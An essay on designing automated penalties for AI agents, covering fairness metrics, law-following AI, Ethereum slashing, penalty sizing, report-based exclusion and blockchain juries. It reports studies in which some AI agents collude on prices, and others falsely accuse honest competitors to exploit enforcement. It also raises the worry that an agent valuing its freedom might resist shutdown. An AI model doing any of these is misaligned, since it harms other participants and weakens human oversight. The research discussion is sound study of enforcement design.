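People can share an ethical value and still disagree about what it requires. Part of the disagreement about fairness is mathematical. Suppose a lending platform slashes the deposit of any AI agent that treats two groups of applicants unfairly. The agent flags applicants it expects to default and refuses them loans. In both groups, 80% of the applicants it flags would have defaulted (a precision of 0.8), and it fails to flag 20% of those who would default (a miss rate of 0.2). But the share of applicants who would default (the base rate) is 50% in group A and 20% in group B.

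With 1,000 applicants in each group, the results are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would default | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged by the agent | 400 | 160 |
| All applicants flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Reliable applicants flagged by mistake | 100 of 500 | 40 of 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A flag is equally trustworthy in both groups, and the agent catches the same share of defaulters in each. But a reliable applicant in group A is four times as likely to lose a loan by mistake. The general formula, which the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017, is

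false-positive rate = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*),

where *b* is the base rate, *v* the precision and *m* the miss rate. If the base rates differ and some flags are mistaken, an agent that catches any defaulters cannot have the same precision, miss rate and false-positive rate in both groups.

Suppose the platform requires a false-positive rate of 5% in both groups. If the agent still catches 400 defaulters in group A, it may wrongly flag only 25 reliable applicants. Precision in group A rises to 400/425, or about 94%, so the probability that a flagged applicant would default now differs between the groups. The agent would also need better information about group A, and that information may not exist.

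Equal approval rates are another possible definition. The original agent approves 50% of group A and 80% of group B, so it does not meet this definition either.

The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS, a program American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, wrongly labelled black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The program's maker replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. Each side was using a reasonable definition of fairness, but the program could not satisfy both definitions.

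There can be good reasons to choose one definition of fairness over another. If wrongly refusing a loan does more harm than wrongly granting one, that is a reason to equalise false-positive rates. Critics can also question the base rates, since group A may default more often partly because lenders charge it higher interest. But somebody has to make these judgments before the program can slash a deposit, and another reasonable person could defend the penalised agent.

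In American credit law, the legal definition of discrimination has changed while the ethical dispute over it continues. For decades, the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act recognised an "effects test", under which a lender's practice could be discriminatory because of its results. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible, has now removed the test in a final rule. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reported that the agency would stop using statistical analyses to identify unintended discrimination under the Act. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and set the rule to take effect on 21 July 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that opponents have challenged the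 rule in court and that both sides will not finish filing their arguments until 12 January 2027.

On 21 July, a program enforcing federal credit law would have had to stop penalising agents for unequal results alone, and it might have to start again if the court strikes down the rule. The agents' decisions could stay the same throughout. People who thought in June that unequal results were unfair have no new ethical reason to change their minds, though Huang's survey suggests that a few might anyway.

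### Whether only the law can justify a penalty

The credit rule may be controversial, but it has a text, a start date and a court that can review it. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, use features like these to argue for designing agents to follow the law instead of moral principles. Democratic lawmaking gives law more legitimacy. Lawyers can find it in a small set of authoritative sources, legal prohibitions tend to be more precise than moral ones, and courts can settle disagreements about what they mean. These advantages matter even more for penalties, because a penalty takes someone's money.

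The principle of no punishment without law strengthens the case against penalising "unethical" bookings. It allows a state to convict people only of acts that were already offences when they committed them. The European Convention on Human Rights contains the principle, and the US Constitution bans retroactive criminal laws. The principle lets people know in advance what they risk, and it stops officials from inventing an offence to punish someone they dislike. A penalty for "unethical" bookings offers neither protection. The owner of the restaurant agent can't look up whether the validators will judge a booking by whether it breaks a promise or by whether it leaves tables empty.

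Defenders of penalties based on ethics or social norms usually point out that professions and companies already punish lawful but unethical conduct. A medical board can take away a doctor's licence over a relationship with a patient, even where the relationship is legal. Online marketplaces remove sellers for behaviour that no law forbids.

Courts have sometimes accepted very open wording too. In *Parker v. Levy* (1974), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of an army doctor who had urged black soldiers to refuse to fight in Vietnam. One of the charges was "conduct unbecoming an officer and a gentleman". Taking an agent's deposit for an ethical breach may seem mild compared with a prison sentence based partly on that charge.

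These examples don't fully support the reply. The Supreme Court relied partly on military custom and on earlier decisions that had narrowed the phrase. Professions usually publish a code, teach it to their members and hear the accused before imposing a serious sanction. In *In re Ruffalo* (1968), the Supreme Court overturned a lawyer's disbarment from a federal court because he had learned of one charge only after he had testified. Penalties therefore don't have to come from a legislature, but an institution normally has to turn its ethical views into something like law before it punishes anyone.

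A booking platform could do the same by announcing that no agent may hold more than two tables for the same user on one evening, and slashing the deposits of agents that break this rule. Owners would know the rule when they joined, much as traders know an exchange's limit on cancelled orders. The platform would not have to prove that either ethical framework was correct.

The justification weakens when owners have no realistic alternative. If one platform handles nearly every restaurant booking in a city, joining it is hardly voluntary, and expulsion could put an agent's owner out of business. When the European Court of Human Rights decides whether a state's penalty counts as criminal, it considers the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty as well as how the state's law classifies the offence. A similar approach would suit private schemes, whose rules should come closer to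 the standards expected of criminal law the more an owner stands to lose and the harder it is to go elsewhere.

Penalizing only breaches of law would also leave a great deal of wrongdoing unpunished. Kolt and colleagues point out that the law often does not address important moral questions. They add that breaking the law is sometimes morally right, as with some acts of civil disobedience. A program that enforced only the law would still fine an agent for such an act.

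This suggests that validators could more safely use ethical judgment to cancel or reduce penalties. The principle of no punishment without law protects the accused, so it gives no reason to object to such leniency. Chaffer's panel would have a much stronger case for using ethics to excuse agents than for using an unwritten ethical view to punish them.

### How an agent could learn a social norm

Lack of notice is less of a problem with social norms, because members of a group usually know what the others expect, but an AI agent new to the group may not. It needs what the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls normative competence, the ability to detect social sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them and adjust. For example, a competent booking agent would notice that several restaurants had stopped accepting its reservations and work out that the cause was its late cancellations rather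 than the size of its parties.

Hadfield and her co-authors define this ability mathematically. Let θ stand for the norms and sanctions of a community, *V*\*(θ) for how well an agent would do there if it knew them all, and *V*(θ) for how well the actual agent does. The agent is competent to within ε if, averaged over the communities it might enter,

*V*\*(θ) − *V*(θ) ≤ ε.

If an agent can learn a norm only by breaking it and being penalized, ε cannot be zero. A program that fines agents without explaining why will therefore fine even a highly competent newcomer until it has learned the rules.

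Competence doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because a competent agent might still cancel late whenever it expects to go unnoticed. Hadfield and her co-authors measure compliance separately, by counting the disapproved acts an agent commits beyond what one would expect from the community's norms, including acts that nobody is likely to punish.

Agents also can't learn a norm if people punish different things. Suppose half the restaurants in a city refuse agents that cancel late, and the other half refuse agents that ask for a window table. An agent learns little from each refusal. Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast argue that groups need a shared way of classifying acts as punishable or acceptable. Small groups can develop one through conversation, but large groups usually need an identifiable institution, such as a court, to fill gaps and settle disagreements. Ordinary people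 do much of the punishing by refusing to deal with offenders, so the institution has to be clear, stable and neutral enough for them to follow its judgments.

Hadfield and her co-authors propose similar institutions for AI agents. A community's representatives would write and update a document on acceptable conduct, and agents could query a software service before acting. In one example, a supplier's salesperson sends a purchasing agent emails that disparage a racial group. Some communities would expect the agent to find another supplier, while others would consider the salesperson's opinions irrelevant to the purchase. The agent can't tell from general principles which kind of community it is in, but it could find out from the service.

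Having an institution write the norm down would give agents fair warning and give a penalty program something definite to enforce. It would also make the norm more like legislation, because the written version would remain in force until the institution revised it, even if people's expectations changed.

The theory also explains how norms become stable, but a stable norm can be bad. For example, a community can coordinate on shunning people who marry outside their religion. Hadfield and her co-authors want democratic procedures to decide who runs the institutions. This would make the institutions more accountable, but majorities can still endorse cruel norms.

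### Conventions that agents create

AI agents can also develop their own patterns of behavior. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, put agents in groups of 24, each running on a single language model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and otherwise both lost 50. The agents could see only their last five interactions, and their instructions did not mention a wider group.

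Whole groups settled on a single letter with all four models tested. With three of the models, they did so within about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

Groups settled on some letters more often than chance would predict. In a version with only Q and M, agents with no history showed no clear preference, but the groups still tended to settle on M. Ashery and colleagues traced the bias in one model to how it reacted to failure. After trying M and then Q and failing to match either time, an agent returned to M 85% of the time, but after the reverse sequence, it returned to Q only 45% of the time. The bias appeared only after the agents had interacted, so testing each one alone at the start would have missed it.

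Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the other letter, to see how many it would take to overturn an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2% of the group (one agent in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. One convention was so weak that the group abandoned it without any outside pressure.

The letters the agents chose had no moral significance. Agents lost points for failing to match, but no one disapproved of their choices. In Bicchieri's terms, the agents created conventions, so the experiment doesn't show that agents form social norms. The models are also old by now. The results are still a warning for any scheme that learns its norms by observing agents, because a quirk of one model could become the standard, and a few persistent agents could sometimes change that standard.

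### Penalising what 90% of agents avoid

A simple scheme based on social norms would penalise any conduct that at least 90% of agents on a platform avoid. If 90% of booking agents stopped cancelling late, the program would begin fining the rest. The scheme would need no legislature or ethical theory and would update as behaviour changed.

However, the rule measures only what agents do, which is half of Bicchieri's definition. Perhaps 95% of agents never contact restaurants through a text relay service, because few of them act for deaf users. The program would fine the other 5% even though nobody disapproves of what they do. The platform could also survey what people disapprove of, but the penalty would then have to wait for human opinion.

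The rule would also punish agents for improving on current practice. Suppose every agent conceals how likely its user is to cancel, and then a few start telling restaurants the truth. The program would fine those few because more than 90% of agents still conceal the likelihood, and it would keep fining honest agents until they made up 10% of the total.

Averaging makes this worse. Suppose the share of agents that conceal the risk falls by five percentage points a month, and the program uses a 12-month average to smooth out random changes. After six months, 30% of agents are honest, but the average share that conceal the risk is

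100 − (5/12)(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 91.25%.

The program will keep fining the honest agents until the seventh month. In practice the fines would probably slow the change or prevent it. Averaging over a shorter period would reduce the delay, but conduct could then become punishable over a single weekend. Owners would have no fair warning, because whether their agents had broken the rule would depend on what everyone else's agents were doing at the time.

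Agents, or the people who run them, could also manipulate the norm. Suppose 15 of a platform's 100 agents offer restaurants a small deposit to secure a table. The practice is safe, since only 85% of agents avoid it. A competitor that wants it banned can add *n* new agents that never offer deposits, until

(85 + *n*)/(100 + *n*) ≥ 0.9.

This takes 50 agents, which may cost very little to create. An operator that controls more than 10% of the agents can also protect any practice by having all its agents adopt it.

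Counting owners instead of agents would make this kind of manipulation harder. It would not help if most owners used the same model, because their agents would tend to behave alike. One developer's update could then suddenly change the norm, even if no owner's expectations had changed.

Majority conduct can also be harmful. If nine in ten firms in a market colluded, as many did in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' simulation, the program would fine the one that competed. A platform could still use the 90% figure to choose which conduct people should review, since unusual behaviour is sometimes a sign of trouble and a review need not harm the agent.

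## What an automated penalty does to an AI agent

A booking platform can avoid these problems with a published limit, such as two tables per user each evening. Suppose a program takes $50 from the deposit of any agent that books a third. The platform still has to decide whether the $50 is a penalty, a price or compensation.

### Penalties, prices and compensation

A price is a payment for doing something permitted, while a penalty is a loss for doing something forbidden. If the platform sells the right to hold a third table for $50, an agent that pays has done nothing wrong. If the platform sets a penalty instead, it would prefer that nobody had to pay it. The legal scholar Robert Cooter drew this distinction in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), arguing that prices suit lawmakers who can measure the harm an activity does, while sanctions suit those who know what conduct they want but can't easily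 measure the harm.

Compensation goes to the victim and matches the victim's loss. If an empty table costs a restaurant $80, a $50 deduction that the platform keeps does not compensate the restaurant. Incapacitation makes further breaches impossible, for example by blocking the agent from booking at all.

People can treat a penalty as a price. In a study published in 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini followed ten day-care centres in Haifa where some parents collected their children late. Six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels for arriving more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting, but the fine led them to see the extra time as a service they could buy.

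An AI agent that weighs every cost against its user's goal may treat a penalty as a price from the start, as those parents eventually did. If a user would pay $60 to have a third restaurant to choose from, the third booking is worthwhile even with a $50 deduction. A platform that wants to forbid the booking rather than charge for it can raise the deduction with each repeat and eventually suspend the agent, which sellers rarely do to good customers.

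### Slashing on Ethereum

The most established automated penalties apply to validators, the computers that maintain a blockchain such as Ethereum. Each validator's owner deposits at least 32 ether, Ethereum's currency. The validator occasionally proposes a block, which is a batch of new transactions, and regularly votes on which blocks belong in the shared record. According to *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, part of Ethereum's documentation, the program slashes a validator for any of three acts:

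- It proposes two different blocks for the same time slot.
- It casts two different votes for the same point in the record.
- It casts a vote that "surrounds" another of its votes.

Each vote links an earlier checkpoint in the record to a later one. If a validator casts one vote linking checkpoint 3 to 8 and another linking 4 to 6, the first surrounds the second, and the two support conflicting histories. The program only has to check that 3 is less than 4 and 6 is less than 8.

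These faults are easy to prove because validators sign every message with a secret key. Anyone can check a signature, but producing one requires the key. Two conflicting messages signed by the same validator therefore prove the fault, and another validator can put them in a block and collect a small reward. The program needs no oracle because the messages contain all the required information.

The loss has several parts. Ethereum immediately destroys 1/4,096 of the deposit, or about 0.0078 ether out of 32. It also begins to remove the validator, which takes 36 days. The validator earns nothing for voting in that period and keeps paying for missed votes, which adds about 0.05 ether according to Figment's *Beyond the Basics*, a guide from a company that runs validators. On day 18 comes a "correlation penalty" that depends on how many others broke the rules at about the same time:

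penalty = min(*B*, 3*SB*/*T*),

where *B* is the validator's deposit, *S* the total deposits of validators slashed within 18 days either side, and *T* all the deposits on the network. An isolated offender pays almost nothing under this formula and loses about 0.06 ether overall, less than 0.2% of its deposit. If validators with 5% of all deposits offend together, each loses 15%, or 4.8 ether. If a third offend together, each loses everything.

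Rated, a company that tracks validators, says in its guide *Slashing on Ethereum* that the immediate loss used to be 1 ether. The Electra upgrade of 2025 cut it by a factor of 128. One reason was that merging validators was good for the network, but owners might avoid it if a mistake could cost them too much. *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251* compares options for keeping a credible threat against serious attacks without discouraging such changes.

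The old penalty had also mostly hit people who were not attacking anything. In *Slashing*, a chapter of the online Ethereum guide eth2book.info, Benjamin Edgington traces nearly every slashing to an owner who ran the same validator on two machines, perhaps to keep it online if one failed. He knows of one case that was part of an attack. The signatures proved what the owner had done, but not why. The correlation penalty partly makes up for this by treating many simultaneous faults as more dangerous than a single one.

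The same method would suit some duties of AI agents. If a trading agent signs contracts to sell the same 100 shares to two buyers, the two signatures prove that it made incompatible promises. But signed orders can't prove manipulation, because they show only that the agent placed them. A thousand agents built on the same model might also make the same innocent mistake after an update, and Ethereum's correlation penalty would punish them as if they had conspired. But the penalty would also give owners a reason to use different models, just as it encourages Ethereum's validators to run different software.

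### Penalties on other networks

Ethereum's approach is one of many. Alston (2024), in *Comparing Slashing Penalties on Proof-of-Stake Networks*, analyzed the seventy largest networks that rely on deposits. Alston, Bugge and Lehr (2025), in *Automated Penalty Institutions on Staked Blockchain Networks*, extended this work to a slightly different sample. They count something as a penalty only if it takes away what a validator already has, so a missed bonus doesn't count.

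Most networks punish validators much more heavily for signing conflicting messages than for going offline. Of 75 networks that take a percentage of the deposit for conflicting signatures, 63 take between 4% and 6%. For going offline, 65 of 79 networks take no more than 0.25%. An offline validator does little harm by itself, while conflicting signatures could be part of an attack.

Similar percentages can produce very different losses. Alston and colleagues calculated what a validator with the minimum deposit would lose for conflicting signatures. The loss was $1.04 or less on a fifth of the networks and more than $5,400 on another fifth, with a maximum of $375,600. A penalty of $1.04 can hardly deter a deliberate attack. Networks that share code tend to have similar penalties, so Alston and colleagues suspect that many designers copied their settings from other networks, which would make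 the popularity of 5% weak evidence that it works.

These networks penalize conduct regardless of motive. Alston and colleagues defend this because a real attacker would try to make an attack look like a mistake, and a program designed to judge intent would often excuse attackers and penalize honest mistakes.

People play a small part in deciding these penalties. Some networks let validators accuse one another and leave the verdict to human judgement, and a few allow appeals. On a network called Q, a written constitution sets out the grounds for slashing, but members called root nodes propose each slashing and choose its size. Root nodes often had to reveal their identity and expertise to get the role. Alston and colleagues found such discretion to be uncommon. At least one major network, Cardano, has no automated penalties for validators.

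Automatic penalties suit these networks because a validator's job is narrow and the network's designers defined it completely in advance. Even so, designers disagree about how large the penalties should be, and Ethereum has changed its amounts several times.

### How large a penalty has to be

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' deterrence condition shows how a deposit can be too small to deter a breach. If a breach gains an agent's owner $100 and the program catches one breach in four, the penalty has to exceed $400. Slashing an entire $300 deposit would cost the owner only $75 per breach on average, leaving a $25 profit. A larger deposit would solve this but could shut out people who can't afford it. Better detection would also help. If the program caught half of all breaches, the penalty would only have to exceed $200. Expelling the agent can also make up the difference. If the agent would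 have earned another $150 by staying, the owner loses $450 in total, which is enough.

An automated penalty also works only if the deposit is still there when the program discovers the breach. Among the networks that Alston and colleagues compared, the longest wait to withdraw a deposit was 28 days. That is enough time to detect conflicting signatures, but an investigation into market manipulation can take years, and by then the owner may have withdrawn the money.

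Mistakes add another cost. Suppose the rule is unclear and the program also penalises 5% of lawful acts. A $400 penalty then costs owners

0.05 × $400 = $20

for every lawful act, so an owner who cares only about money will stop doing anything worth less than $20. An agent that could have made 1,000 lawful trades worth $15 each will make none of them, and $15,000 of value disappears without anyone having broken a rule.

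In that example, no penalty is the right size. It would have to exceed $400 to deter the breach and stay below $15 / 0.05 = $300 to preserve the lawful trades. In general, with *g* for the gain from a breach, *v* for the value of a lawful act, and *p* and *q* for the chances that the program penalises each, a suitable penalty *S* exists only if

*g*/*p* < *S* < *v*/*q*.

If no suitable range of fines exists, raising the fine won't create one. The designer has to make the rule clearer, which lowers *q*, or detect more real breaches, which raises *p*.

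The calculation is also slightly too generous, because it compares a breach with doing nothing. Agents more often choose between an unlawful and a lawful way of doing the same task. If the unlawful way gains $100 more, obeying the rule reduces the chance of a penalty from 25% to 5% but doesn't remove it. The penalty must then exceed

$100 / (0.25 − 0.05) = $500,

which raises the cost of each lawful act to $25. Wrongful penalties therefore discourage lawful conduct and also weaken the reason to obey.

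### Whether an AI agent has anything to lose

All these calculations assume that the loss influences what the agent does. Kolt (2025) doubts this in *Governing AI Agents*. People respond to fines and prison because they value money and freedom, but AI agents value neither by default. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that "robots don't necessarily care about money" and will maximise whatever their designers programmed them to maximise. Loss of reputation may not affect them either.

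Kolt warns that giving agents human-like interests might backfire. An agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest whenever it handled a user's money. If it valued its own freedom, it might resist being switched off. Kolt also thinks penalties often address the wrong problem, because many agents do harm through incompetence. For example, fining a customer service agent that misstates a refund policy won't give it the correct information.

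An AI agent doesn't fear slashing, but the penalty can still change its behavior because its owner loses the money. The owner can limit what the agent does, replace the model or hire a person to supervise it, and these measures can fix incompetence as well as bad motives. The market for validators supports this. Alston and colleagues report that companies have built systems to prevent accidental faults and advertise that Ethereum has never slashed them.

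An automated penalty works less well when the person who pays can't change the agent. A user may lose a deposit because of a flaw that only the developer can repair, so the problem is partly one of who should be liable. Owners also react more slowly than their agents, and an agent could use up its deposit in seconds, before the owner has read the first notice. Occasionally, it may be hard to say who has lost anything. Alston and colleagues mention an AI agent that accumulated enough ether to become an Ethereum validator. Slashing that ether may not deter anyone if nobody expects to withdraw it.

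Another reply is that an agent can take penalties into account without valuing money for itself. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave their simulated firms the goal of making a profit and deducted fines from that profit, so the models needed no self-interest beyond the task. The conflict of interest Kolt describes doesn't arise here either, because the agent avoids the fine for its owner's sake.

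The experiment supports this reply, with some limits. The researchers graded each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion). The average was 3.10 without rules, 3.02 with a written ban and 1.82 with enforced sanctions. In markets where both firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, the ban seemed to worsen collusion, raising the average from 2.93 to 3.60, while sanctions lowered it to 2.07. Strong or severe collusion still occurred in 24% of all runs with sanctions, compared with 71% of runs without rules.

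Fines and warnings probably accounted for most of the program's effect, because suspensions were rare. The program issued 303 warnings but suspended firms only 12 times. It rejected 244 other requests for suspension because the suspected collusion had not lasted long enough. Firms could also earn credits towards a smaller fine by moving away from the forbidden pattern for two rounds, though they earned only 30 in all. The experiment doesn't show how much each part contributed.

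Bojja and E (2026), in *Learning to Behave*, also found that telling language-model agents about a norm, which they call "cheap talk", had little effect by itself. Compliance improved when they combined the norm with enforcement that caught some of the breaches. The agents' behaviour tended to settle early and then persist, which suggests that a penalty may work better if it comes soon after the first breach. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' program, the first sanction took effect fairly quickly, around the fifth round on average.

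However, an agent that responds to fines in this way treats them as prices rather than penalties, so it will break the rule whenever the expected gain is larger than the expected fine. That may be acceptable for a third restaurant table, but not for fraud, which the law forbids even when the fraudster would gain more than the fine. For conduct like fraud, designers need an agent that refuses, or a program that blocks the act or removes the agent.

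### Removing agents that break the rules

Exclusion works whether or not the agent minds it, because an agent without access to a market can't manipulate that market. Kolt notes that shutting down an agent can be expensive if people rely on it for something important, and that some agents may be able to resist.

Excluded agents can also come back, which is a more common problem. On most blockchains nobody knows who owns a validator, so an owner can take what remains of the deposit, top it up and rejoin under a new identity. Alston and colleagues therefore regard even "permanent" removal as temporary in practice. Halpern, Kash and Logan point out that fines have the same weakness in open systems, since an agent can leave before it pays. A deposit partly solves this because the program already holds the money. To keep an agent out, though, a platform has to link each identity to a person or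 company and exclude copies of the agent that the same owner starts.

Exclusion also makes wrongful penalties more serious, especially if rivals can cause them. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this in three simulated environments. In one, agents marketed products on social media; in another, chatbots competed for users; in the third, fishing companies shared a lake whose fish could run out. The norms came from real documents, including Meta's advertising standards and a United Nations code on fishing.

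Half the agents in each simulation were "good" and half "bad". The researchers created some of the bad agents by training a model on unrelated harmful material, such as bad medical advice. They created others by instructing a model to win at all costs or, in some versions, to misuse the enforcement system. Agents could report one another for breaking the norms. Under the simplest mechanism, a reported agent was removed immediately and earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

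Bad agents broke the norms more often, and they also exploited the mechanism by reporting competitors that had done nothing wrong. The agents trained on unrelated material did this without being told to. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the mechanism removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. It did better in the fishing simulation, where the same trained agents mostly reported accurately. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that the accurate reporting was also self-interested, because a competitor that overfishes harms everyone who shares the lake.

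They then compared five mechanisms. The table shows how well each one scored at removing agents that broke the norms while sparing the others. In this comparison, the agents that broke the norms were those trained on unrelated material. Random removal would score 1, and higher is better.

| Mechanism | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every reported agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
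| Check each report with a small AI model first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check reports, and remove agents that make false ones | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Give more weight to reports from reliable agents | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Do the same, with escalating penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing agents for a false report did worse than chance with chatbots, even though the rule seems fair. Good agents sometimes made honest mistakes, and the small model that checked the reports also made errors. The same mechanism had the best score in five of the nine tests with instructed bad agents, mainly when their instructions encouraged misuse. Those agents made so many false reports that they were removed quickly.

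The last two mechanisms keep a reliability score for each agent. It starts at 2/3 and depends on the number of valid reports *v* and false reports *f*:

reliability = (2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *f*).

A single report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check, but a report from an agent with a poor record triggers one only if other agents make the same accusation. An agent can exploit this by mixing honest and false reports. After ten of each, its reliability is 12/23, or 0.52, not far below its starting value.

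The escalating version replaces *f* with *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*), so each false report counts for more than the one before. If *k* is 3, the same agent's reliability falls to 12/178, or about 0.07. A single mistake still reduces a good agent's influence, but false reports never get an agent removed.

The escalating version came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent, and its lowest score across all 12 was 1.77. In eight of the 12, it also needed less computing for checks than the mechanism that checked every report. No mechanism was best everywhere, but this one would be a sensible choice for a platform that doesn't know what kind of bad agents to expect.

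The scores measure which agents each mechanism removed. They don't show whether the threat of removal made any agent behave better, which is what Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested. Ye and Steinhardt used another language model to decide which agents had really broken a norm, and it agreed with a more expensive AI judge on 81% to 89% of agents. For norms as contested as fairness or manipulation, some of the "correct" removals might therefore be open to dispute.

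The simulated agents also couldn't return after removal. On an open network, an agent with a reliability score of 0.07 could rejoin under a new name and start again at 2/3. The platform could give newcomers a lower starting score, but honest newcomers would then find it harder to get a real breach checked.

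## Who decides the disputed cases

The better mechanisms in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations relied on a small AI model to check whether a reported agent had broken a norm. Ethereum needs no such check for its validators, because two conflicting signatures prove the fault. Most misconduct by AI agents leaves no such proof, so a penalty scheme also needs someone to judge it.

### Faults that a program can prove

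Eigen Labs, which develops a system for pledging deposits as security for online services, sorts faults by who can recognise them. A program can prove some faults by checking signed messages or rerunning a calculation. Other faults are "intersubjective", which means that any two reasonable people who were paying attention would agree about them. For example, an oracle might report the price of one bitcoin as one dollar, which people can check but a blockchain can't. Finally, only the victim can be sure of some faults. If the operators of a storage service leak a customer's secret, outsiders can't tell whether the customer is lying about the leak.

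Most breaches of law or ethics are at best intersubjective, meaning that only agreement among reasonable people can establish them. If an agent takes payment for a camera lens and sends an empty box, anyone who sees the box will recognise the fraud, but nothing on a blockchain shows what was inside. Manipulation and unfair lending often don't meet even that standard, because two reasonable people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the agent did wrong.

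Eigen Labs asks each service to specify unambiguously, in advance, when a participant loses its deposit. This is good advice for a price feed, but nobody can follow it completely for a norm with open texture.

Eigen Labs also rejects slashing whoever disagrees with the majority, because a dishonest majority could then take the deposits of honest participants. Instead, an accuser destroys some of their own tokens and issues a new version of the currency in which the accused have lost their deposits. Everyone else chooses which version to treat as real. If they ignore the new one, the accuser has wasted the tokens. This could work against an oracle that prices bitcoin at one dollar, since nearly everyone would choose the same version. In a dispute about fairness, the holders might split, leaving one currency in which the accused lost their deposits and another in which they kept them.

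### Juries that earn money by agreeing

Kleros, an arbitration service on Ethereum, has settled more than 1,000 disputes since 2019, according to *Accord* (Schuh, 2026), which proposes a similar service for another blockchain. People who want to be jurors lock up tokens, and a program picks a jury from among them at random, with better odds for those who have locked up more. Jurors vote in secret, and those on the winning side earn fees and a share of the outvoted jurors' tokens.

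The rewards are meant to make jurors read the evidence. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) points out that a juror who earned nothing for a good decision would do best to flip a coin. But the program has no way to check which decision is right, so it pays jurors for agreeing with each other.

The theory behind this comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who noticed that people can often coordinate without talking. Two friends who forgot to name a meeting place in a city may both go to the main station. Jurors who can't see one another's votes also need an obvious answer to converge on, and for a plain factual question the truth is the best candidate.

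The incentive changes when a juror expects the others to get the answer wrong. Let *p* be the chance that an option wins, *G* the gain from voting for the winner and *L* the loss from voting against it. A vote for that option earns, on average,

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

This rises with *p*, so a juror who cares only about money should, as Schuh puts it, "vote the expected final winner". In Schuh's example of a three-person jury, with tokens worth a dollar each, a juror on the winning side of a two-to-one vote earns about $107 and the loser forfeits $200. Suppose a juror is convinced that an agent manipulated the market but sees a 90% chance that the jury will clear it. With those sums, voting to clear the agent earns

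0.9 × $107 − 0.1 × $200 ≈ $76,

while voting honestly loses about $169.

Schuh answers that appeals go to larger juries, of up to 31 people, and that the program pays every juror according to the final verdict. A juror who is outvoted at first can therefore profit later, but this gives a juror reason to vote for an unpopular, correct view only if they expect an appeal and expect the larger jury to agree. In 2020 *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* found no study of how often Kleros juries were wrong, and called the idea that they converge on the truth a conjecture.

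Lower-court judges also try to predict how higher courts will rule, but their salaries don't depend on predicting correctly, and they can explain why they dissent.

### Whether Zelenskyy wore a suit

UMA, another blockchain service, settles disputes for the betting site Polymarket. Someone proposes an outcome and puts up a bond. If nobody challenges it, the outcome stands. If somebody does, people who have staked UMA's tokens vote, and their votes count in proportion to their stakes. According to UMA, voters have 24 hours to submit hidden votes and another 24 hours to reveal them, and they lose 0.1% of their stake for each wrong or missed vote. According to UMA's voting guide, the correct vote is "determined by what the consensus of voters chose".

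In 2025 Polymarket took bets on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. Under the terms quoted in Protos' *Polymarket suitgate*, "yes" would win if a photograph or video showed him in a suit between 22 May and 30 June. On 24 June he attended a NATO event in a dark jacket and trousers. The BBC called the outfit a black suit, but some traders objected that it lacked traditional elements such as a tie.

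In Polymarket's Zelenskyy suit market, the first proposed answer was "yes", but after nine days and several challenges the market settled on "no". A menswear expert saw arguments for both answers. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* puts the total trading volume at $242 million, more than 57% of it from the last six days, after the event had ended. Volume counts every trade, so the final payout was smaller.

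Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* records that 93.25% of the votes in the last vote went to "no suit" and 5.44% to "yes". But voters were also predicting one another. Shares in "yes" never rose above 20 cents on the dollar in the final days, which Polymarket Guide attributes to traders expecting UMA to follow its earlier decisions. A voter who thought the outfit was obviously a suit would still have saved money by voting "no", so we can't tell from the result how many voters thought it was a suit.

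Following earlier decisions is a respectable reason for a verdict, and courts often do it, but the losing traders saw only a vote percentage and got no explanation. Many of them suspected manipulation. The Defiant reports that the ten largest voters accounted for about 30% of average participation, but that nobody had proved wrongdoing. Craig, writing for DL News, quotes the defence that voters have "a strong incentive to follow Polymarket's rules" because the value of their tokens depends on the system's reputation.

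That incentive had already failed once, in March 2025, when a $7 million market on a minerals deal between the United States and Ukraine settled on "yes" although the two countries had not reached an agreement. Schuh attributes the result to a single participant with about a quarter of the voting power. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* that a final vote defines the correct answer, so people who lose money to a false result have nothing to appeal to. They propose letting anyone post a bond to send the result to a more trusted reviewer, who could slash the stakes of voters who got it wrong. They would also allow a vote on a market only if the voters had more to lose than an attacker could gain.

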